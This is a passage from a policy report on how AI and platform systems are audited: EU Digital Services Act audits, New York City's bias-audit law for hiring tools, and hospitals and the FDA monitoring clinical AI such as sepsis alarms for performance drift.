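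An auditor could also have asked basic questions about the platforms' published numbers. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, added up the content removals in Instagram's first transparency report. The total was 76.3 million, but the listed categories accounted for only 4.9 million, so readers could not tell what the other 71.4 million removals were for. The gap may be innocent, because the total includes unlisted violations and the next report showed 29.6 million removals for spam alone.

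### How X changed auditors

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that only FTI, X's auditor, gave negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced systemic risks. X told FTI that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed but never produced it. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving borderline posts online while limiting their reach, because X had counted the policy as a safeguard without considering that it might create risks.

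X refused to follow the recommendations, arguing that the European Commission was already investigating the same duties and might disagree with FTI. X hired BDO for the second round, and BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The guidance advises auditors in many cases to withhold an opinion where the Commission is investigating, since the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. First-round audits of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had all omitted opinions in this way. Holznagel finds no legal basis for these omissions, which leave the public without an independent opinion on compliance where the regulator has most reason to doubt it.

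Of the 19 services in both audit rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X replaced an auditor that had failed it with one that it could expect to withhold judgement. This doesn't prove that X wanted an easier auditor. The DSA allows companies to change auditors, and some other EU laws require them to do so periodically.

### Later rounds and the Commission's response

In the second round, at the end of 2025, the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself. Because each service receives many opinions, the negative ones were still spread across 19 of the 23 audited services (Compact, 2026). These figures don't establish whether platforms complied better or auditors became more lenient.

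Platforms were still publishing the third round's reports on 1 December 2026. In one of them, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Scott and Jahangir explain in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) that Pornhub refuses to check ages across its whole site. Pornhub argues that doing so would endanger adults' privacy and send users to less safe sites, but FTI rejected that argument. The case suggests that a company may keep an auditor that criticises it and still not act on the criticism.

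The Commission and national regulators spent much of 2025 searching the first reports for the most common risks, according to *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025). They have used the audits less visibly in enforcement, where the Commission relies on its own legal findings. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules and has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. When it fined X, the Commission had still not formally addressed whether auditors may withhold opinions during its investigations.

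### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Who is allowed to audit | The company still chooses from the list |
| Rotation | How long an auditor can depend on one client | The company may choose a more lenient replacement |
| Liability | What a bad audit costs the auditor | Auditors may avoid giving opinions |
| Assignment by a regulator | Who chooses the auditor | There may be too few qualified firms without conflicts |
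| Public auditors | Who employs the auditor | Budgets and political pressure |
| Protection for outside researchers | The risk of investigating without permission | Researchers may still lack internal data |

Gujarat's old system combined accreditation, rotation and the threat of losing a certificate, yet false reports were routine. Accreditation can keep out unqualified firms, but someone still has to check the work of accredited ones. In American financial auditing, a 2002 law gave this job to an oversight body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them.

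Liability can discourage auditors from giving opinions when the law is unclear. Albert suspects that platform auditors withhold opinions partly because they fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. A better rule would punish auditors for inventing results or claiming to have done tests they skipped, but not for honestly interpreting an unsettled law. The Commission could also require auditors to give an opinion during investigations and let them state what evidence they lacked.

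Assignment by a regulator is the only arrangement with experimental support, and that support is for the Gujarat package as a whole. For hiring software, a regulator could charge each provider a fixed fee and assign it an auditor for three years. The regulator would also have to set the scope and criteria, or the auditor might test the provider against the provider's own definitions. Assignment would be harder for the largest platforms, because few firms can handle such large audits and many of those firms already work for the platforms. A legal settlement can also put an outside reviewer in place, as one did for Meta's housing advertisements.

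Public auditors don't need to please a client, but they may face other outside pressure. Albert describes the Commission as slow and cautious in its enforcement on systemic risks, partly because it expects a backlash from American technology companies and the Trump administration. A regulator may also have far too few staff, as Colorado's budget for its new AI law suggests.

Outside researchers can ask questions that a company might prefer to avoid. Solarova and colleagues recommend using automated accounts that behave like particular kinds of users and record what a platform shows them. In an earlier study of TikTok, the accounts had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed them. An auditor who only read TikTok's description of its explanations could easily have missed this. Legal protection from retaliation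 would make such work safer for researchers.

### What hired auditors can do that outsiders can't

Defenders of hired auditors reply, with good reason, that these auditors have access and skills that outsiders lack. No outside researcher could have asked X for its missing risk assessment, and automated accounts can't show what a company's staff knew about a problem or whether they followed their own procedures.

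But auditors don't always make much use of their access. EY inspected code and documentation for YouTube's recommender system, and reported that the main parameters matched those in YouTube's public explanation. That is useful, but it is little evidence of whether the recommendations harm anyone. The accounting firms' skills also have limits. Solarova and colleagues note that their methods, such as inspecting records and interviewing managers, come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. A recommender system, however, may change within days.

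The argument also isn't a reason to let the company choose the auditor. An auditor assigned by a regulator could have the same legal right to data and the same expertise. In the Gujarat experiment, audit firms that worked in both the treatment and control groups reported more honestly in the treatment group, and they didn't need new skills to do so.

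## New York City's yearly audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. It has not worked well, mainly because few employers publish audits, many of the published audits contain little information about how a tool treats real applicants, and the city has rarely checked them. Employers also choose and pay the auditors of their hiring tools, but this has been a smaller problem.

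### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* dates from the last month of Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration. After two delays, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess people for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year.

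The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling or similar methods, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, explain how narrowly the agency's rules define that phrase. An employer is covered only if it does one of these things:

- It relies on the tool's score, ranking or label alone.
- It gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
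- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

New York City's law applies if a company gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decision, and an interview and a work sample 30% each. If the interview counts for 40% and the score for 30%, the law doesn't apply, although the software is the same and a low score can still keep someone from getting the job. Colorado's new law would probably cover both cases.

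DCWP's official guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds limits. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be remote but attached to one. Screening applicants counts as an employment decision, but searching a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply does not, because those people haven't applied for a specific job.

The auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates how often each group scores above the median. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, an audit can contain up to 23 rates (2 + 7 + 14), each with an impact ratio. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city doesn't require audits to cover age or disability, so an audit that covered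 only the required categories could not reveal the age discrimination that Mobley alleges against Workday.

The employer must then post a summary on its website or link to one. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the rates and ratios, the number of people in each category, and the number whose race or sex is unknown. The employer must also say when it started using the tool. It must tell applicants who live in the city, ten business days in advance, that it will use a tool and which qualities the tool assesses, but a general notice on the careers page is enough. The employer has to offer a human alternative only if another law requires one, for example because of a disability.

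Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job advert or per applicant. They put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is the total for a single violation at the top daily rate.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles complaints under the city's anti-discrimination law. According to Wright and colleagues, Local Law 144 was supposed to let applicants use the published figures to decide where to apply, which would push employers and vendors towards fairer tools.

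### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

Publicity can work only if employers publish their audit results. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black reports finding only five companies' results in September 2023, two months after enforcement began, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

Wright and colleagues ran a larger search about five months after the law took effect. They had 155 students act as job-seekers and look through the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

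The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such tool, or given its score too little weight to be covered. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or had posted an audit where nobody could find it. Some may never have heard of the law. An outsider cannot distinguish these employers from covered employers that ignore their duties, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to explain its decision to anyone. The researchers call this "null compliance". A search like theirs can count the employers that visibly comply, but it cannot show how many are violating the law.

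Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers also stopped using the software, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to publish the same figures for human recruiters.

Employers with poor audit results have the most reason not to publish them. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish audits under a local law. The fine for not publishing may be much smaller than the cost of a discrimination case. This may help explain the favorable results in the audits that Wright and colleagues found, where 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Because employers chose whether to be in the sample, that figure is very weak evidence about hiring tools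 in general.

### What the published audits contain

Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors and studied the public comments on the draft rules, and Gerchick and colleagues summarise the results. Auditors reported serious trouble getting the data they needed. They worried that the loose rules would let bad actors choose favourable data or follow only the letter of the law. The public comments showed that industry lobbying had shaped both the definition of a covered tool and the decision to leave out age, disability and pregnancy.

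Gerchick and colleagues then collected and examined every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which took six researchers hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law would not cover all such software.

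At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each report contains many ratios. The earlier sample had about 15 low ratios (4%), enough for each of its 13 distinct reports to have one.

An audit has about 20 ratios, and one may be low by chance, particularly in a small group, so the 53% does not mean that half the tools discriminate. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results that included a low ratio, the tool had selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

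The table shows which of the researchers' findings the city's rules permit.

| Finding | How common | Do the rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits | Yes, if the summary says how many |
| Invented or other test data instead of real records | 16% of reports | Yes, if there are too few real records |
| No job or position named | 62% of audits | Yes |
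| No date of first use | 86% of audits | No |
| An impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits | No, since the rules divide by the highest rate |

The rules allow the most damaging problems. In several audits, far more applicants lacked race or sex data than had it. The researchers calculated that including these applicants could have pushed as many as 70% of the ratios below 0.8. The city also forbids auditors to estimate race or sex, for instance from names, which avoids errors and intrusion but leaves the data missing.

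As a partial remedy, Gerchick and colleagues suggest publishing the selection rate of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. In the earlier example of 100 men, 100 women and 50 people of unknown sex, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. If the auditor also reported that the tool had passed 20 of those 50, the range would narrow to between about 0.62 and 1.0. Employers already have this information, so publishing it would cost them almost nothing.

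Test data can make an audit meaningless. In one case, the auditor used a standard programming function to generate applicants' scores at random. Random scores put about half of every large group above the median, so the impact ratios come out close to 1 whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. During the rule-making, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* described the law as making employers account for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers". But DCWP, "to allow for flexibility", required only that the summary explain where the test data came from.

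Even when an audit uses real records, they may come from other companies. An employer can rely on an audit that pools several employers' data if the employer contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's hiring tools that seem to include results from the same calculations. The employers may have pooled their data or shared an audit, but the reports don't make this clear. Someone applying to JetBlue therefore can't tell how much of the published result is based on JetBlue's applicants.

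The required comparison at the median also doesn't account for the cut-offs that employers use. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting gaps between groups at every point in the range of scores, so that readers could see the gap nearest to an employer's real cut-off.

The researchers also found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though employers without one may have stopped using the tool. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the year before, so they could not have revealed drift. Employers often posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the previous one.

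Some companies made strong claims about their audit results. One dashboard marked every result for a tool in green, although the audit used only test data. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave "pass" verdicts to tools even though demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on anything.

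### A regulator waiting for complaints

DCWP did not want to be an AI regulator. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She said the agency had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue to take an "education-first approach".

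A low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply. The agency asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which applicants who never received a notice are unlikely to know. Applicants also can't know how much weight the employer gave the tool's score, which determines whether the law applied.

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, tested this system for July 2023 to June 2025 and called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. State auditors posed as members of the public and called 311, the city's helpline, to complain about hiring tools. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told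 one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under this law and so would gain from stricter enforcement. The firm did the audits for a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. These violations are unproven, and one company could account for several, but a few borderline judgements can't explain so wide a gap. DLA Piper reports that the agency didn't use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

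All 32 companies came from lists that academics and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The review therefore covered only employers that had done at least part of what the law requires, and the agency had not looked for those that had published nothing.

Wright and colleagues say the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that it has this power and rarely uses it. The auditors' view seems more plausible, since the agency had already reviewed 32 companies without waiting for a complaint about each. However, those reviews involved reading public websites, which is easier than making a company reveal what software it uses.

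DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult technical experts, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way of finding violations without relying on complaints. It also declined to investigate all the possible violations the state auditors had found, though it might look at some.

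### What changed in 2026

The agency has since gained a new commissioner and more money. Samuel Levine, who took over in January under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In May, he told the council that the agency could now employ 561 people, its highest number ever, although only 409 of those positions were filled (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). It expects 181 new positions by the 2029 financial year. This growth weakens the agency's argument that it lacks resources, though the city has also given it several other new laws to enforce.

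Levine's testimony also listed the agency's recent cases, including $5 million from three delivery apps and $1.5 million from Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees, but none under Local Law 144. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) chose the Comptroller's report as the New York development that employers should know about. It would probably have chosen a major case if the agency had announced one. No fine under the law seems to have become public by early December, though the agency could have opened investigations or settled cases quietly.

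This may change. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October report in a newspaper for the city's public employees, says Levine's strategy on AI is to enforce existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, names algorithmic decision-making as one of his early priorities and notes that the agency has a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them.

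It is harder to tell how many of its December promises the agency has kept. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explains what people can report, but in August 2026 it still said enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023. The council has not tightened the audit rules. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not change private employers' duties.

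### Three faults that need different repairs

People often describe the law as a failure of enforcement, but a stricter agency would fix only part of it.

| If the city changed only | What would improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The definition, to cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants | Employers couldn't avoid the law by adjusting how much weight they give a score | Audits could still rest on random scores, and the agency might not notice |
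| The content of audits | Published figures would describe real applicants at the employer's own cut-off | Most employers could still publish nothing |
| Enforcement | More of the covered employers would publish each year and include the required details | Employers outside the definition would owe nothing, and an audit could be lawful but uninformative |

The evidence is clearest about what the audits contain, because anyone can read them. Random test data and comparisons at the median would be just as unhelpful even if every employer in the city published its audits on time.

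It is much harder to tell whether the law's definition or its enforcement explains why employers have posted no audit. If most of these employers are outside the law, the council needs to change the definition, but if most are covered and ignoring it, DCWP needs to investigate. DCWP could get a rough answer by asking 100 of them, chosen at random, what software they use and how much weight their recruiters give the output. If 40 turned out to be covered, the true share would probably be between 30% and 50%. But DCWP declined to set up this sort of proactive search.

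Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the agency before using a covered tool, and the agency to keep all the audits on one public page. That would make audits easy to find and stop employers from overwriting old ones, but employers that consider their tools exempt would still not register them. To address this, the city could adapt the EU's approach to exempt high-risk systems by requiring employers to register any tool that ranks or scores applicants and, if they consider it exempt, to say why. Some would give false reasons, but the agency would have a stated reason to check.

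### What the law has achieved

The law's defenders can fairly reply that nobody had these figures before. The EEOC, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, normally sees a company's selection rates only after a complaint. Local Law 144 put some of these rates on public websites, and Gerchick and colleagues have compiled them into a dataset anyone can use. The faults in the audits are known only because the audits are public. By comparison, Jin and colleagues could find only five of the roughly 100 audits they believe exist for one brand of DNA software.

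The lack of a pass mark is defensible. A fixed minimum ratio of 0.8 would have failed some fair tools by chance and encouraged auditors to choose data that reached the threshold. An employer that only has to publish its results can be more honest. But this assumes that publishing a bad result is safe. At present, an employer that does so attracts lawsuits and scrutiny, while one that publishes nothing attracts neither. To get honest figures, the city would have to make publishing nothing riskier than publishing a low ratio.

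The law also created work for audit firms where there had been little. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports. These firms now have experience getting hiring data from employers and vendors, which auditors would need under any future audit law. But the current rules don't reward them for careful work, since an audit of randomly generated scores can meet the same legal requirement as one that follows thousands of real applicants.

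## Auditing systems that change: clinical AI in hospitals

New York City lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year, but a tool's performance can change much sooner. Hospitals are a good place to study this problem because many use software that predicts which patients will become seriously ill, and they often learn within days whether a prediction was right.

### Why an audit result expires

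Suppose an auditor tests a hospital's sepsis alarm in January. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The alarm calculates a risk score from each patient's record and alerts a nurse if the score passes a cut-off. The auditor finds that it catches 60% of sepsis cases before they develop. By December that figure could be wrong, even if nobody has changed the software.

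The hospital's patients may have changed. For example, a new cancer centre would bring in more people whose blood counts are abnormal for reasons other than infection. New laboratory equipment may give slightly higher readings for the same blood. Changes in how staff record data can also affect the alarm, because it works only from what they enter. If a new form stores temperatures in a different field, the alarm may stop receiving them.

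Staff also change how they respond to alerts. A nurse who has checked 20 alerts and found one real case may be slower to check the next. The alerts then help fewer patients, even though they are as accurate as before.

Suppliers also update their models, and an update that improves average performance can still make a tool worse for one hospital's patients. The hospital usually knows about updates it installs itself, but it may not know about updates to an application built on another company's language model.

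Suppose a hospital buys a tool that drafts discharge summaries, and the supplier sends patients' notes to a general-purpose model run by another company. If that company replaces the model, the summaries might start to leave out drug allergies, even though the hospital has changed nothing. A contract can require the supplier to keep using one version and to give notice before switching. But companies retire old models, so the hospital will eventually have to retest the tool.

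The hospital could catch such a change by keeping 200 sets of old notes for which a pharmacist has listed the allergies, and running them through the tool every week. If the tool used to omit allergies from two summaries and now omits them from ten, the software has probably changed, because the notes are the same. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the hospital should first run the set several times to see how much the count normally varies. If results on the old notes stay the same while results on current patients get worse, the cause is more likely to be a change in the patients, the records or the staff.

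### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured its AUROC, or how well its scores separated patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

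*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that a sepsis-alert model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. It adds that clinicians hadn't recognised how poor the model was because they see alerts one patient at a time. Those error rates imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of those 66 stays and 159 of the other 934.

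One cause may have been that the model used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a warning based on the order may come too late to help.

The 2021 test shows that a result from one place may not hold in another. Other outside tests of the same model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The 2021 test isn't evidence of drift, since the model may never have worked as well in Michigan as Epic's figures suggested.

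Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Staff received alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

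| Model and test | AUROC found | Epic's own figure | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan (2021) | 0.63 | 0.76–0.83 | 12% |
| Version 1, four health systems (2026) | 0.65–0.84 | – | 7–14% |
| Version 2, four health systems (2026) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.83–0.86 | 13–26% |

The last column isn't fully comparable between the two studies, because the researchers in the 2026 study set each cut-off so that the model caught 60% of cases, while in the 2021 study it caught 33%.

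The new version is clearly better, but hospitals still can't rely on each other's results. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. With Emory's cut-off, Michigan would have missed many more patients. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The model therefore caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there, though staff may have recognised many of the early cases themselves.

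By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 for live predictions. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan test.

### Why a successful alarm can look inaccurate

A warning is meant to prevent the event it predicts, so its accuracy is hard to check afterwards. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. An alarm flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. Doctors treat all 200 and prevent 40 of the 60 cases.

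| | Without treatment | As the records show it |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 100 | 60 |
| Cases the alarm flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Share of cases flagged | 60% | 33% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 30% | 10% |

The alarm has prevented 40 cases of sepsis, but it looks much worse than it is because those cases appear in the records as false alarms. If the supplier then retrained the model on those records, the new version might treat the same warning signs as harmless.

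Treatment can also make an alert look too accurate. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, it may be counted as a correct prediction. They found that the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived. This is reassuring, but the rate could also have stayed the same if the alerts prevented about as many cases as they caused to be wrongly labelled.

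A hospital can avoid both problems by first running an alarm silently, so that its scores can't affect treatment. The four health systems couldn't do this with version 2 because they depended on sepsis alerts for patient care. A hospital can also introduce the alarm in a few randomly chosen wards at a time and compare deaths between wards with and without it. This measures whether patients benefit, which matters more than whether the predictions look accurate, but detecting a difference may require many patients.

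### Monitoring step by step

Monitoring starts with a baseline. The hospital in the earlier example has about 20 sepsis cases a month, and its alarm catches 60% of them. If this figure came from a silent test, the hospital should measure again after staff start receiving alerts. Otherwise it might mistake the effect of successful treatment for a fault in the alarm.

Next, the hospital chooses what to measure. The share of cases caught matters most, but the hospital must wait for each outcome and have someone confirm it. The number of alerts per day and the share of records with missing temperatures are available immediately, so they can reveal a broken data connection before patients come to harm. The hospital should also measure how often and how quickly staff act on alerts.

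It then sets a limit for each measure, and crossing the limit triggers an investigation. Investigators can start with the easiest checks: whether data still reach the model, whether the supplier has changed anything, and whether old test cases still produce the same scores. If those checks find nothing, investigators can look at changes in the patients and in how staff respond.

The remedy depends on the cause. Retraining won't help if nurses ignore the alerts, and it may be unnecessary if repairing a data connection fixes the problem. If the hospital retrains the model or changes the cut-off, it needs a new baseline. If the alarm is doing harm and nobody can fix it quickly, the hospital should switch it off.

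In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, who runs the medical-safety nonprofit ECRI, urges hospitals to decide who can suspend an AI tool across a unit, and who can declare it safe to use again, before they introduce it. Hospitals need to make these decisions even though one person may be able to override an alert. Schabacker also doubts that human review gives much protection unless the hospital checks how often reviewers catch serious errors.

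### Repeated tests and false alarms

A limit should separate a real decline from bad luck. The hospital might test every month whether the share of cases caught differs significantly from 60%, at the 5% level. As with any series of significance tests, false alarms add up. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one in 12 independent monthly tests is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46, or 46%

If a hospital tests an AI system every month at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm over two years is 71%, assuming the tests are independent. Testing at about the 0.4% level each month (5% divided by 12) would bring the yearly risk back to about 5%. But that makes real declines harder to detect, and a monthly test is already weak. If the share of cases the AI caught fell from 60% to 45%, a test of 20 cases at the 5% level would detect the decline only about one month in four.

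Sequential methods combine the evidence from all the months so far. Abraham Wald developed one of the best known, the sequential probability ratio test, for quality control during the Second World War. The hospital first specifies the decline it wants to detect, here from 60% to 45%, and starts a running score at 1. After each sepsis case it multiplies the score by one of two numbers:

- 0.55 / 0.40 = 1.375 if the alarm missed the case, because misses are more likely after a decline
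- 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 if the alarm caught it

The hospital investigates if the score reaches 20. If the alarm still catches 60% of cases, the chance that the score will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the hospital checks it. If the alarm misses 37 of the first 67 cases, the score is 1.375³⁷ × 0.75³⁰ ≈ 23, so the hospital would investigate after a little over three months.

This version is slow to detect a decline that starts late. After a normal year, the score would typically have fallen to about 0.00002, and a decline that began then would take about 15 months to trigger an investigation. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, fixes this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With the same limit of 20, it would detect the decline after about 52 cases on average, or two and a half months. However, resetting the score makes false alarms inevitable in the long run.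 In this example, one would occur about every two years, which seems tolerable.

### What the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and has authorised more than 1,600 devices with AI features. Authorisation doesn't always give a hospital much of a baseline for later audits. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that, of 1,357 authorised AI devices, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

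The FDA also doesn't oversee every prediction tool. *AI as health care*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes how the agency has relaxed oversight of software whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review independently. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that the FDA has examined a tool just because it came with the patient-record system.

Manufacturers generally "lock" authorised devices, so the model doesn't keep learning from new patients. Locking prevents uncontrolled changes to the software but not changes in the hospital. For planned updates, manufacturers can use a predetermined change control plan, which describes what they may change, how they will test each change, and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective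 (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*).

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The update had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data the developers hadn't used for training. The developers also had to confirm that the new version was no worse for particular groups of patients.

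The FDA issued its current guidance on these plans in August 2025. A plan doesn't allow a manufacturer to replace its model with any other or let the model learn without supervision, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out. A supplier that builds on another company's language model may struggle to write such a plan, because it can't specify changes that the other company hasn't announced.

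*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The researchers call this a missed opportunity to improve devices, though they couldn't say what deters manufacturers from using the plans.

The rules on performance in use are less developed. Hospitals and manufacturers can report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after sale, notes that a gradual decline in performance isn't a reportable event. If an alarm went from catching 60% of cases to 45%, the decline might never appear in the FDA's database, because no single missed case would look like a malfunction.

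In January 2025 the FDA acknowledged, in draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, that performance may degrade in use. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, another law firm's commentary, describes monitoring plans in which manufacturers would set out how they detect and correct changes in performance and look for causes such as shifts in the input data. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed finishing it among its priorities for the next 12 months. The EU has written post-market monitoring of high-risk systems into law.

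Devices that use generative AI have no specific framework yet. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess and monitor them. It proposed judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that approach but asks the agency to refine it. The FDA has received more than 500 comments.

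The most promising development is an FDA contract with ECRI to track AI devices in hospitals. According to a Taiwanese news report, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款* (康, 2026), participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data, and ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory. A public website will show the results. This would give hospitals evidence that doesn't come from the manufacturer, but in November ECRI was still recruiting hospitals.

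### Which hospitals test their models

Until such a system exists, most of the work falls to hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey in which 71% of American hospitals reported using predictive AI in their patient-record systems in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82% had tested at least some models for accuracy on local data, 74% had tested for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after launch. Fewer had done so for all or most of their models.

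| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
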